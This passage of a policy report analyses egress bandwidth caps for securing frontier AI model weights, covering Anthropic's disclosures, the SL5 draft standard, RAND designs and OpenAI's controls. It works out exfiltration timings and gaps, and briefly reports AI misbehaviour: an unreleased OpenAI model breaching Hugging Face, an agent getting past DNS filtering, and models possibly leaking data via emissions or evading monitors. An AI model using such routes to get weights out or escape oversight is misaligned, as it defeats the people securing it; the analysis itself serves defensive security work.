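Few outside analysts have discussed Anthropic's bandwidth limit specifically. Rinberg and his colleagues are the most positive. In a post about their research on verifying a model's answers, they call Anthropic's upload limits a simple way to exploit the size of the weights. But one of them works at Anthropic, and in the post they argue for the method rather than test the company's settings.

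A LessWrong discussion of the same research also covered the method's main weakness. A company such as OpenAI might send out about 1 TB of text a day. If a frontier model is also about 1 TB, a limit high enough for that traffic would delay a thief by only about a day. A commenter objected that the thief would have to use all of that capacity, so every customer request would fail for 24 hours and somebody would notice.

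On that view, the important quantity is the capacity left over after normal traffic. A service needs some spare capacity for busy periods. If it sends 1 TB a day on average and its limit is 50 percent higher, a thief could send 500 GB a day without displacing any normal traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take two days, and stealing a useful 100 GB copy would take less than five hours. To judge Anthropic's limit, an outsider would therefore need to know both the limit and how close it is to normal traffic. A tight limit makes theft more disruptive and easier to notice, but it also makes a sudden rise in demand more likely to interrupt the service.

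The blogger at rud.is reports that the August 2026 document names egress bandwidth limits among ten controls on weight security. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether one applies to the bandwidth limits. In Anthropic's February list of ten controls, the only marked redaction was under two-person approval, and the one-sentence entry on egress had none. The blogger credits Anthropic with stating openly that its protections do not cover nation-state theft, but does not assess the bandwidth limits separately.

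Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was grateful for the August report because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His moderately positive verdict assumed that the company had not silently left out the worst. He was judging Anthropic's candor in general, so his verdict does not show that any particular control works.

Anthropic's egress limit depends on how quickly the company notices a problem, and some incidents in the August report are relevant to that. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic then contained the problem within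 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

The contractors were using models, not copying them, so a bandwidth alarm would have been unlikely to go off. But the case shows why a company should measure response time from the start of an intrusion. If copying went unnoticed for two weeks, a limit would have to be below about 660 kbit/s to keep a 100 GB copy from leaving. If Anthropic could stop the copying within 90 minutes after it began, a limit of about 150 Mbit/s would be enough.

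### What Anthropic has not disclosed

The table compares what Anthropic said in May 2025 about its egress limit with the appendix on weight security in its February 2026 Risk Report.

| Detail | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The numerical limit | No figure | No figure |
| The boundary it covers | "Secure computing environments" that hold weights | "Sensitive environments" |
| Whether it adds up all connections | Not stated | Not stated |
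| Whether hardware enforces it | Not stated | "Network-level restrictions" |
| Coverage at cloud partners | Partners need equivalent controls; egress limits are not among the examples | Not stated |
| Exceptions and bypasses | They exist for the controls in general; no number | Not stated |
| Results of attempts to get weights out | Anthropic ran simulated attacks; no results | Not stated |
| Auditors' findings | Audits produced "important suggestions"; no details | Not stated |

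The rud.is account of the August 2026 report does not mention any of these details for the egress limit either, though it mentions redacted caveats that may concern the limit.

An outsider who knew the numerical bandwidth limit and the model's size could calculate the minimum time needed to steal the model. Anthropic describes the size only as "multi-terabyte", but even an approximate figure for the limit would show whether the company relies on stopping a theft within hours or has weeks to respond.

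The bandwidth figure means little without knowing the boundary where the limit applies. A limit around a research cluster would leave out the servers that answer customers, and even a limit around all of Anthropic's own systems could leave out its cloud partners. If Anthropic named the boundary, an outsider could check whether it encloses every place that holds the weights and whether answers to customers count toward the limit.

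An outsider would also have to know whether the limit is an aggregate one shared by all servers or a separate one for each server, since Anthropic's description fits both. If 10,000 servers each had a limit of 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controlled them all could take a 1 TB model in about 13 minutes. Under one shared limit of 1 Mbit/s, it would take about three months.

Unless hardware enforces the limit, an intruder who had compromised Anthropic's other systems might be able to raise it. "Network-level" suggests that the limit is set outside the server that holds the weights, but a network administrator could still be able to change it in software.

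Clinton has said that ASL-3 applies everywhere, but ASL-3 has never required an egress limit, so it is still unclear whether Anthropic's limit applies at its cloud partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic clarified this, outsiders would know whether the limit also protects the copies of the weights there or leaves a simple way around it.

The number of exceptions and bypasses would be useful mainly as a trend. A company that cut its exceptions from 40 to five would be making progress, but the capacity of the largest remaining exception would be more informative than the count. In 2025, Anthropic planned to better measure how promptly it resolved exceptions, so it may already have figures it could publish.

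An exception to a control can last a long time if it also turns off the records that would reveal it. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to rud.is, Anthropic handled about 133 million exchanges with data-labeling contractors without the filters that block biological weapons requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. An egress limit could fail in the same way if a connection were exempt from both the cap and the traffic count, although this incident did not involve bandwidth. Outsiders would therefore want to know how Anthropic looks for unknown exceptions, as well as how many it already knows about.

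Test results would be the most direct evidence of whether the egress limit works. A useful result would include what access the testers started with, how much data they got out, and how long the security team took to notice. If the testers started with an ordinary employee's laptop and never reached the weights, they would have tested other defenses, not the egress limit. It would be good evidence that the limit and the monitoring worked together if testers with full control of a weight server got out only 2 GB before the security team stopped them.

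Auditors' findings could show whether anyone independent had examined the egress bandwidth limit. Anthropic has several well-known security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, some of which required audits. These certifications cover a company's general security controls and management, so they are not evidence that an auditor tried to exceed a bandwidth limit. Outside audits of Anthropic's early ASL-3 design led to suggestions for improvement, but the company did not say whether any concerned egress.

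### The case for secrecy

RAND advises organizations at SL4 to treat significant details of their weight security as sensitive, and Anthropic has practical reasons to do the same at ASL-3. A thief who knows the alarm threshold can stay just below it, and one who has a list of exceptions would know which connections to attack. Details about a cloud partner could also expose that company's other customers, and Anthropic may not have the right to publish those details.

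Habryka accepted part of this argument. After Clinton declined to discuss partnerships, Habryka said he would not press for details, because information that lets outsiders verify a defense can also help attackers. He remained skeptical of an assurance backed only by Anthropic's word.

In the August report, Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents, partly to keep them out of the data used to train future models. A model that learned how to evade its monitors could be harder to control. The blogger at rud.is called the omission reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency. Anthropic would have the same reason not to publish a list of unmonitored routes out of its network.

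A bandwidth figure can also reveal commercial information. If a company announced that all its outgoing connections together carried at most 10 Mbit/s, competitors would know that it could not send more than about 310,000 tokens a second in plain text. If it gave the limit both in gigabytes and as a share of the weights, anyone could calculate the size of the model.

These reasons do not apply equally to all eight details. A thief gains a lot from a list of exceptions but much less from knowing a hard cap on the total, since knowing that a cable carries 1 Mbit/s does not make it carry more. An intruder could also estimate the cap from inside by sending data, but might set off an alarm. Secrecy is most valuable when a limit is weak or has gaps, which is also when the public has the most reason to want the information.

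### The case for disclosure

Anthropic publicly changed its wording on insiders in May 2025, so critics could compare the old and new versions and argue about the change. They cannot do the same if Anthropic changes its bandwidth limit, because it has not published the figure.

The insider exclusion also removed an informal check. The critic who objected to it in May 2025 noted that employees with security experience can judge their company's defenses by considering how easily they could steal the weights themselves. With those employees out of scope, the company could be meeting its commitment even if they could steal the weights easily. If the company published a specific bandwidth limit, staff could compare it with what they see at work and would have a reason to speak up if the two differed.

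Disclosure could also help other developers decide whether to limit egress bandwidth. They would benefit from knowing how low Anthropic could set its limit before the limit interfered with research or customers, even if Anthropic didn't disclose the current setting.

Anthropic has already published comparable figures for other defenses. According to rud.is, the August report gives the share of each kind of internal AI traffic that Anthropic's monitors examine, which ranges from 100 percent to 0.02 percent. A misbehaving AI agent or a dishonest employee could use those figures to choose a route that the monitors rarely check, but Anthropic withheld only the specific ways to disable monitoring. It could similarly publish the total egress limit and keep the exceptions secret.

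How much disclosure matters also depends on which attackers the policy is supposed to stop. Karnofsky's main concern at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. He also came to doubt that the policy should be so detailed, since a company cannot easily know in advance which measures will matter. But a less detailed policy gives outsiders less to check, so they would have to rely more on reports of what the company has done.

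Evidence would matter more if Anthropic adopted the protections it recommends for the industry's most dangerous models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) notes that those recommendations extend to insiders up to and including the chief executive. A private assurance from management would be weak evidence for a control meant to restrain management.

### Between secrecy and full publication

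Anthropic could publish the limit as a share of the weights, as RAND does in its recommendations. This would hide the model's size and the volume of traffic, as long as Anthropic did not also give a figure in gigabytes. The table shows what readers could work out from three possible statements. The last column uses a 1 TB model only to show the scale.

| Published total limit | Time to take all the weights | Time to take a useful copy a tenth of the size | Plain text allowed for a 1 TB model |
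|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent per day | 5 days | 12 hours | 580,000 tokens per second |
| 1 percent per day | 100 days | 10 days | 29,000 tokens per second |
| 5 percent per year | 20 years | 2 years | 400 tokens per second |

In the statement, the company would have to name the model, explain how it measured the model's size, and make clear that the limit covers all connections combined. If several models use the same network, the company could give the share for the smallest model that needs protection.

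Anthropic could instead publish the minimum time needed to send a useful copy of any protected model through the network, such as ten days. This would reveal neither the rate nor the size, and it would directly address the company's aim of detecting a theft before it is complete. But readers would have to trust Anthropic's estimate of how small a useful copy can be. If a new compression method halved that size, the minimum would fall from ten days to five without any change to the network.

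An outside auditor could check a statement of either kind by examining the real limit, the exceptions and the traffic records, then publish only whether the statement was true. The scope of the audit would matter more than the auditor's endorsement, because "The company has egress controls" could be true of almost any limit. An informative opinion would confirm that a stated total covered every environment that held model weights, that it included the exceptions, and that someone who controlled the servers could not raise it.

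The auditor could also give testers full control of a weight server and have them try to send out a file of random data as large as the weights. Using random data would let them measure the limit without putting the model at risk. The auditor could then publish how much data got out before the security team responded, while keeping the routes secret until Anthropic had closed them.

Anthropic has already allowed an outsider to test another of its defenses. According to rud.is, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The public learned about the test and that it found problems, but didn't get instructions for exploiting them.

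Anthropic could also publish limits it has replaced. If it has tightened its limit since May 2025, it could disclose the original setting with little risk, because that setting no longer protects anything. Readers could then see how preliminary the first version was. If Anthropic published each figure a year after replacing it, readers could see whether the limit was getting stricter, but they would learn of any loosening only after a delay.

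All of these options are harder to carry out at cloud partners, because only Amazon, Google or Microsoft can let an auditor inspect the networks they operate. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's systems could confirm the setting Anthropic had requested, but would have to take the provider's word that its equipment enforced it.

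## The 2026 SL5 draft standard and RAND's secure data center design

Anthropic has not said exactly where its egress limit applies, whether hardware enforces it, or how low it is. The March 2026 draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a physical cap on egress at the edge of the isolated area where the weights are in use, but gives no figure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities meant to stop the same attackers as the SL5 draft through strict separation, one-way links and verified rules for messages.

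### Who wrote the draft

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that Reiner runs. They wrote the draft with four colleagues. The group grew quickly. Thiergart put it at about 40 people in May 2025, IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says about 50, and the draft mentions a technical track of 100 people.

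The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, but does not ask them to adopt it now. The first version therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and staff vetting.

The acknowledgments name Jason Clinton and three other Anthropic employees, as well as Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. According to the draft, the people listed contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all its contents. The list is good evidence that developers' security staff helped shape the draft, but not that either company will follow it.

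The requirements form an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each control, the draft reprints NIST's text and adds guidance for SL5. NIST leaves blanks for details such as how often to run a test, and the draft fills in some of them and leaves the rest to organizations. The overlay shows organizations that already use the catalog what SL5 would add, but it is incomplete because SL5 would also require most controls from existing high-security standards, which the task force plans to map in later versions.

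*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the web edition's latest update to June 4, 2026, but still labels the edition version 0.1. The egress control has the same wording on its web page, the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, as it did in March.

### An isolated area inside an isolated network

The draft describes an SL5 Network that can span several sites but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are isolated subnetworks for systems that need direct access to the weights of "covered models", the models that the organization decides need SL5 protection. Training, fine-tuning and answering requests take place inside an enclave, as does interpretability research that reads the weights. Other research, including experiments that the models design and run, takes place in the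 wider SL5 Network.

The draft allows code to run in an enclave only if it has passed testing and is cryptographically signed, and it bans writing code interactively there. These rules are stricter than one of RAND's 2024 options for SL3, which lets researchers run any code on the weights as long as very little output leaves.

The egress cap applies between the enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network, which is isolated. A thief who got the weights past the cap would still need to get them out of that network, for example on a hidden disk.

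This arrangement also avoids the problem of serving the public under a low cap, because the SL5 Network has no outside customers. The draft is mainly for a developer that is close to automating its AI research. It assumes that the value of such a developer's best model will increasingly come from internal research more than from sales to customers. If most of the developer's income still comes from selling access to that model, keeping it inside the SL5 Network would be very expensive.

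### A physical cap without a number

The control on egress is SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". NIST's version requires organizations to prevent information from getting out and to test this at a frequency they choose. NIST suggests techniques such as enforcing message formats, looking for hidden data and watching for unusual volumes of traffic. It does not suggest a bandwidth cap, so an organization could satisfy NIST's control without one.

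The task force adds "physical bandwidth limitation on outbound flows from Weight Enclaves", with hardware to enforce it. The cap is meant to protect the weights even if nobody notices the intruder, so copying the weights has to take longer than they remain worth stealing. This is a more demanding aim than Anthropic's in 2025, which was to gain time for detection.

A cap on a link that stays open can only delay theft, although the draft says it will "prevent" it. The guidance then says, more carefully, that organizations should set the limit according to the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that theft is "infeasible within acceptable time scales". The draft does not specify an acceptable time scale or repeat RAND's advice to assume that a tenth of the data, or less, would give a thief a useful copy.

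Two organizations could therefore follow the same text and set very different limits. For a 1 TB model, an organization that wanted theft to take a year and ignored compression would allow 254 kbit/s. Another that wanted theft to take 20 years and assumed the thief needed only 100 GB would allow 1.3 kbit/s. The first limit is 200 times as high and would let a thief take the 100 GB copy in about five weeks.

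The SL5 Task Force lists the "specific bandwidth thresholds" among its unresolved questions, and its *Open Questions* page still included them after the June update. It says this is because the thresholds depend on model size and on the threat. Model size alone does not rule out a number, since a limit set as a percentage of the weights, such as RAND used in 2024, adjusts to the size. Choosing one time scale for every organization is harder.

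A lower bandwidth cap means that more work has to move into the enclave, which affects how much space and equipment the enclave needs. Without a specified cap, an organization that starts planning a building years in advance would have to choose its own figure first.

The draft states that the cap works only if covered models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they are not, it calls for "alternative controls" but does not name any. Whether the condition holds also depends on the time scale. If researchers need 200 GB of output a year from a 1 TB model, the model is five times as large as one year's output but the same size as five years' output.

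This assumption may not hold if research is automated. If 10,000 AI agents each sent 1,000 tokens an hour out of the enclave, they would produce about 350 GB of plain text a year. That is about a third the size of a 1 TB model, but only 3.5 percent the size of a 10 TB model. The cap is therefore much easier to work within if the models that automate research are very large.

The draft also sets no combined egress limit for an organization with several enclaves. An intruder in the SL5 Network who also controlled ten enclaves could therefore copy the weights in a tenth of the time that each enclave's cap seems to guarantee.

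### Ways to send less data

The draft suggests several ways to reduce the data that has to leave. The table shows how much they could save under RAND's SL4 cap of 12.7 kbit/s for a 1 TB model, since the draft gives no figure. The sizes are illustrative and assume plain text at 4 bytes per token.

| Data leaving the enclave | Size | Time at 12.7 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| A 500-token answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 42 KB | 26 seconds |
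| The answer alone | 2 KB | 1.3 seconds |
| 10,000 answers from a test of the model | 20 MB | 3.5 hours |
| A short table of scores from that test | 2 KB | 1.3 seconds |
| A program of 100,000 tokens | 400 KB | 4 minutes |
| A 2,000-token plan for the program | 8 KB | 5 seconds |

The most thorough method is to keep data-heavy work inside the enclave, so that only the results need to leave. But each program would first have to pass testing and be signed, which slows exploratory research. This method also gives more software direct access to the weights, although the draft calls for enclaves to contain as little software as possible.

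In the example, removing the model's reasoning before sending an answer saves about 95 percent of the bandwidth. Anyone checking the reasoning for signs of misbehavior would then have to do so inside the enclave or use some of the bandwidth to send out samples.

Aggregating results reduces egress even further, because researchers can often compare two versions of a model by their scores alone. They would still need to see some individual answers to find out why a score changed or to discover a fault the test did not measure.

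The last suggestion is for the strong model to write a high-level plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. At 8 KB per plan, a cap of 50 GB a year would allow about 17,000 plans a day. The results can go back into the enclave without using the outbound allowance.

This works only if the weaker models are capable enough to carry out the plan but not so capable that they need an enclave too. The experiments in which Claude Opus guided Claude Haiku with ten yes-or-no answers do not show how well this method would work, because a full plan contains far more guidance.

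### The cost of keeping an enclave at one site

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility. A developer can have enclaves at several sites but may not connect them directly over a network. Any transfer too large for the cap must use encrypted physical media.

The rule is a serious problem for a developer that wants to train one model at several sites. The sites normally have to exchange gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. A full set of gradients can be about as large as the weights, so sending one set for a 1 TB model at 12.7 kbit/s would take 20 years.

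The draft offers a speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. The sites would exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Carrying 1 TB a day would average 93 Mbit/s, over 7,000 times the rate of the capped link. The main difficulty would be the long wait between exchanges, since sites training a model together usually exchange updates much more often. The draft acknowledges that training across sites may prove infeasible or require very different methods.

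Physical media also create a large exception to the cap, because a device that can hold the gradients can also hold a complete copy of the weights. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" and requires two people to authorize operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. But unlike RAND's 2024 recommendations for SL5, it does not limit how much data a device may hold.

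The task force asks for evidence on whether long-distance links can be secured well enough to make physical media unnecessary. For links between sites in the wider SL5 Network, it already requires two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The task force says new evidence may change its requirements, so it might relax the rule for enclaves if this double encryption proved strong enough. But an attacker who tapped a fast link between enclaves and defeated both devices could then copy the weights without using the capped connection.

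A cap on the network connection also does not stop data from leaving by other means. The draft bans wireless devices and requires shielded racks for enclave systems that process covered models. The shielding should weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Spies can learn secrets from a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and the task force thinks an advanced model might deliberately vary those emissions to send data out.

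### How the draft differs from RAND's 2024 levels

The task force took the name SL5 from RAND, but a developer could meet one version without meeting the other. The table compares the draft with RAND's isolated network at SL5 and its hardware cap at SL4.

| | RAND's SL4 (2024) | RAND's isolated network at SL5 (2024) | SL5 draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | All continuous communication out of the protected setup | All forms of communication out of the network | Data leaving each Weight Enclave for the wider isolated network |
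| How it works | Hardware cap | Several people review each transfer on physical media | Hardware cap |
| Number | About 5 percent of the weights per year | 50 GB per month; each device holds at most 1 percent of the weights | None |
| Main exceptions | Separately approved copies of the weights | Weights inside a specialized hardware security module | Larger transfers on encrypted physical media; other controls for models that are too small |

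The draft's cap is closer to RAND's SL4 than to RAND's SL5. RAND's isolated network relies partly on human reviewers, whereas the draft keeps a connection open between the enclave and the SL5 Network and relies on hardware to limit it. A thief could not get more data through by disguising the weights as research results, but could use the connection continuously without anyone's approval.

The missing number determines which approach is safer. RAND's SL5 limit allows 600 GB a year. The draft's cap would allow about 5 GB a year at 1.3 kbit/s, but about 1 TB a year at 254 kbit/s. The draft's other boundary, between the SL5 Network and the outside world, makes a loose cap less dangerous, but the cap should provide protection even when other defenses fail.

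Compliance with the draft is also harder to check than compliance with RAND's levels. An inspector could confirm that a physical cap exists, but would have no figure to compare it with unless the organization wrote down its assumed copy size and time scale. The draft also lets the organization decide how often to run exfiltration tests. It allows the organization's own security chief or site manager to approve the secure buildings, and lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

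### RAND's design for inference data centers

RAND published its new design on August 4, 2026. It covers only inference (running a trained model), so it avoids the problem of exchanging gradients between sites. RAND describes purpose-built SL5 facilities that divide the system into strictly separate parts. Data diodes, hardware devices that let data through in only one direction, control the flow of data. The parts communicate under formally verified protocols, meaning engineers prove mathematically that the communication follows its specified rules.

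A data center that answers questions has to both receive and send data. With a diode on each link, an intruder could not send weights out through the incoming link or commands in through the outgoing one. But a diode does not limit how much data passes through it, so a fast outgoing link could still carry a whole model out in minutes.

The protocols could limit volume, depending on their rules. A rule allowing one 2 KB answer per second would cap egress at about 63 GB a year, even if RAND did not call it a volume cap. If the rules fixed only the format of the answers, an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in correctly formatted text. A mathematical proof that the system follows those rules would not prevent this.

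RAND's summary of the design attributes its protection to separation, diodes and verified protocols. It does not mention a volume cap, though the full design may include one. To meet RAND's 2024 definition of SL5, a facility would also need the SL4 hardware cap. The two controls complement each other because a diode can prevent an intruder from using the outgoing link to receive commands, while a cap limits how much data leaves through it.

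RAND says developers can build these facilities now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. This is partly because the new facilities have a narrower purpose: they would not train models, and RAND accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the claim still needs a practical test.

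Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Fixed software would suit an agency that needs the same model to do the same job for months much better than it would suit a commercial service that changes frequently. Limited connections would also make it hard to run AI agents that search the web or use outside software.

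### Who would build them

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo proposed that the US government lead a national effort to make SL5 possible. He argued that competition would not produce enough security, because a developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its models, and it falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on protection. Like the task force, he wanted the tools to be ready even if developers did not use them immediately.

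Nevo's proposal covers chips, software, staff, buildings and security operations, and limits on outgoing data are a small part of it. He wanted US agencies to issue guidance on protecting every interface to the weights, possibly through throughput limits, security-reviewed functions and isolated networks. These resemble the three options in RAND's SL3, but he gives no figures.

For buildings, Nevo proposed a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that could run models but not do their initial training, and finally full-scale SL5 data centers. The government would own the full-scale centers, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and run them with private partners. RAND's 2026 design would fit the pilot stage. Nevo thought the pilots could also provide emergency protection for a model whose importance became clear only after training.

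Nevo also called for quarterly test attacks on strategically important AI systems by teams from the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use advanced methods and, in some tests, insiders' login credentials. The SL5 draft lacks both a fixed schedule for exfiltration tests and testers with skills close to the attackers', and these exercises could supply part of what is missing. They could show whether an egress cap held, but someone would still have to decide how low to set it.

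Developers' involvement in the task force is better documented than their opinions of its draft. IST's *Annual Report 2025* mentions encouragement from an unnamed security chief at an AI lab, but that came before the draft. According to a profile of Thiergart by MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, her team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. The profile does not name the developers or say whether the mock data centers include a bandwidth cap.

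Anthropic expressed doubts about isolated networks two months after the draft came out, but it was discussing its own plans, not responding to the draft. Its doubts covered only the next one to two years, a shorter period than the task force's target of 2028 or 2029, so the two positions are compatible.

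## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have said

OpenAI says it restricts running models' outgoing connections by default, and Google DeepMind ties its most capable models to RAND's security levels. Neither company's safety framework includes a cap on how much data may leave. Either company may still have an unpublished cap.

What a developer has said about egress can fall into five classes. It may state a cap on outgoing volume, say that it blocks outbound connections by default, say that it monitors for stolen data, adopt one of RAND's levels by reference, or say nothing specific. The classes describe how much an outsider could check, not how secure the company is, because a developer that has published nothing could have a stricter cap than one that publishes a figure.

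Anthropic has said the most about limiting outbound bandwidth, but it has not published a numerical limit. The passage on egress limiting in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites no other developer for the practice. This is only weak evidence that other developers had said little by April 2026, because the paper was not a survey of companies.

### OpenAI's security standard for High models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main policy on severe risks. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

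OpenAI's framework requires models rated High to have security controls that meet a standard in its appendix. The standard calls for layered defenses, including "network segmentation and controls", as well as strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits, among other practices. "Network segmentation and controls" is broad enough to include an egress limit or almost any firewall rule, but OpenAI does not mention an egress limit.

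The company also aligns its practices with outside frameworks, including NIST SP 800-53, but that catalog does not require a bandwidth cap. The High standard does not refer to RAND's levels, so RAND's output limits cannot be inferred from it.

In the standard, OpenAI promises to publicly summarize findings and key metrics from its security audits, which could make an egress limit easier to check. A summary could include how many gigabytes leave the environments that hold weights each month, or how many connections are exempt from OpenAI's rules. But OpenAI chooses the metrics, and the promise does not mention outgoing data.

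The framework also covers models that might act against their developer's intentions. Its safeguards, which OpenAI describes as illustrative, include limiting a model's internet access, credentials and use of the file system. Limits on internet access restrict where a model can send data rather than how much. OpenAI suggests testing such safeguards with "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to break out of a weaker version. If the model can't, the stronger version will probably hold. A developer could test an egress cap in the same way, by checking whether a model can raise a limit set in software before relying on one set in hardware.

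OpenAI's 2025 framework has no security standard for Critical models. OpenAI committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified a standard.

### From a press report to "restricted egress by default"

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that OpenAI had adopted a "deny-by-default" approach to internet connectivity in its internal systems. The article also described fingerprint scans at sensitive labs, air-gapped parts of the company's infrastructure, and "tenting", which limits information about a project to the people approved to work on it.

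A press report does not commit a company to anything, and OpenAI could have dropped the rule without telling anyone. Ten months later, the company made a similar statement under its own name. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework states, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox isolates the software inside it from other systems.

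This puts OpenAI in the deny-by-default class, although its wording is looser than the press report's. "Restricted" could mean fewer destinations, less data or both. "By default" implies that staff can grant exceptions, and OpenAI does not say how many exist or how much data can leave through them.

It is also unclear whether the restriction applies to the machines that hold the weights. Developers often run the programs an AI agent writes in a sandbox and keep the model on separate servers. Restricting egress from the sandbox would stop those programs from contacting the internet, but would not stop a thief who had taken over the servers from sending out the weights. If "model execution" refers to the servers, the restriction would cover the weights while the model runs, but perhaps not stored copies.

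OpenAI lists the egress restriction under insider threats, next to staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. An insider allowed to change the list of approved destinations could get around the restriction, so its value depends partly on who can approve changes. The 2025 framework calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, which would help if OpenAI counts its egress rules as critical infrastructure.

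In a separate entry on interfaces through which staff can reach model parameters, OpenAI says that this access "is rate limited" and monitored. It does not say whether it counts requests, tokens or bytes. A limit on the number of requests does not limit the volume of data unless the company also limits the size of each response. Suppose 100 researchers can each make 1,000 requests a day. Together they would receive 100 MB a day if each response is 1 KB, or 1 TB if each is 10 MB, which is enough for a full copy of a 1 TB model.

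The entries on weights and interfaces refer to "unreleased" models' weights and parameters. OpenAI may mean models it has not yet launched, or any weights it has not made available for download. On the first reading, these protections might end when a model goes on sale. The second reading is more plausible, because OpenAI describes its overall security program as protecting model weights without that qualification. Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase about hardening access to "unreleased model parameters", which suggests that both companies took it from the same regulatory source.

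OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers by risk but gives one list of security measures for all of them. It therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI tightens its egress restrictions as models become more dangerous. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it could have a stricter limit that isn't listed.

OpenAI promises to record material updates to the document in a changelog, with its reasons, and publish them within 30 days. Readers could compare versions to see if OpenAI had removed the sentence on restricted egress, but they couldn't tell if it had kept the sentence and doubled the number of exceptions.

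### The controls for Astra

OpenAI first had to consider security for a Critical model in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It was introducing stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger protections for weights, and more monitoring. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

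The 2025 framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI allowed some work on Astra to continue, which is consistent with that rule if the new controls were the missing standard, but its announcement did not describe them that way. OpenAI also gave no figure for how fast the weights could leave or how much data could leave in total.

Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In response, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It checked the paused work piece by piece before letting it resume.

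OpenAI designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to give an intruder access to the internet. Testers could check this by taking over one service at a time and trying to reach an outside address. The design implies at least two barriers between a workload and the internet. RAND recommends two independent layers at SL3 and four at SL4.

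These controls limit where traffic can go. An intruder who got past both barriers could still send data as fast as the connection allowed, and OpenAI does not mention a cap that would slow the transfer. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. That filtering also limits where traffic can go, so the incident is not evidence about a volume cap.

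OpenAI has published target response times, which help in judging an egress limit. Its monitoring system looks for signs of data theft, unauthorized access and attempts to defeat safeguards when models use tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

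Together, these two periods add up to an hour. If 100 GB were enough for a useful copy, OpenAI would need to keep the connection below about 220 Mbit/s to prevent a thief from taking that much in an hour. That limit is about 46 times Greenblatt's estimate of GPT-4's text traffic in 2024, so it would leave plenty of room for customers, but it would only be sufficient if OpenAI could count on stopping every theft within the hour.

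The monitoring examines what models do when they use tools, so a human intruder copying files from a storage server might not trigger it. The 30 minutes start when the system flags the activity, which could be long after the copying began. Extending the system would be expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) later added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model, to Astra's system card. Such agents could make an egress limit harder to set, because they generate traffic around the clock and may need to contact many outside services. A thief could more easily hide stolen data in that traffic than in the output of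 a model that only answers occasional questions.

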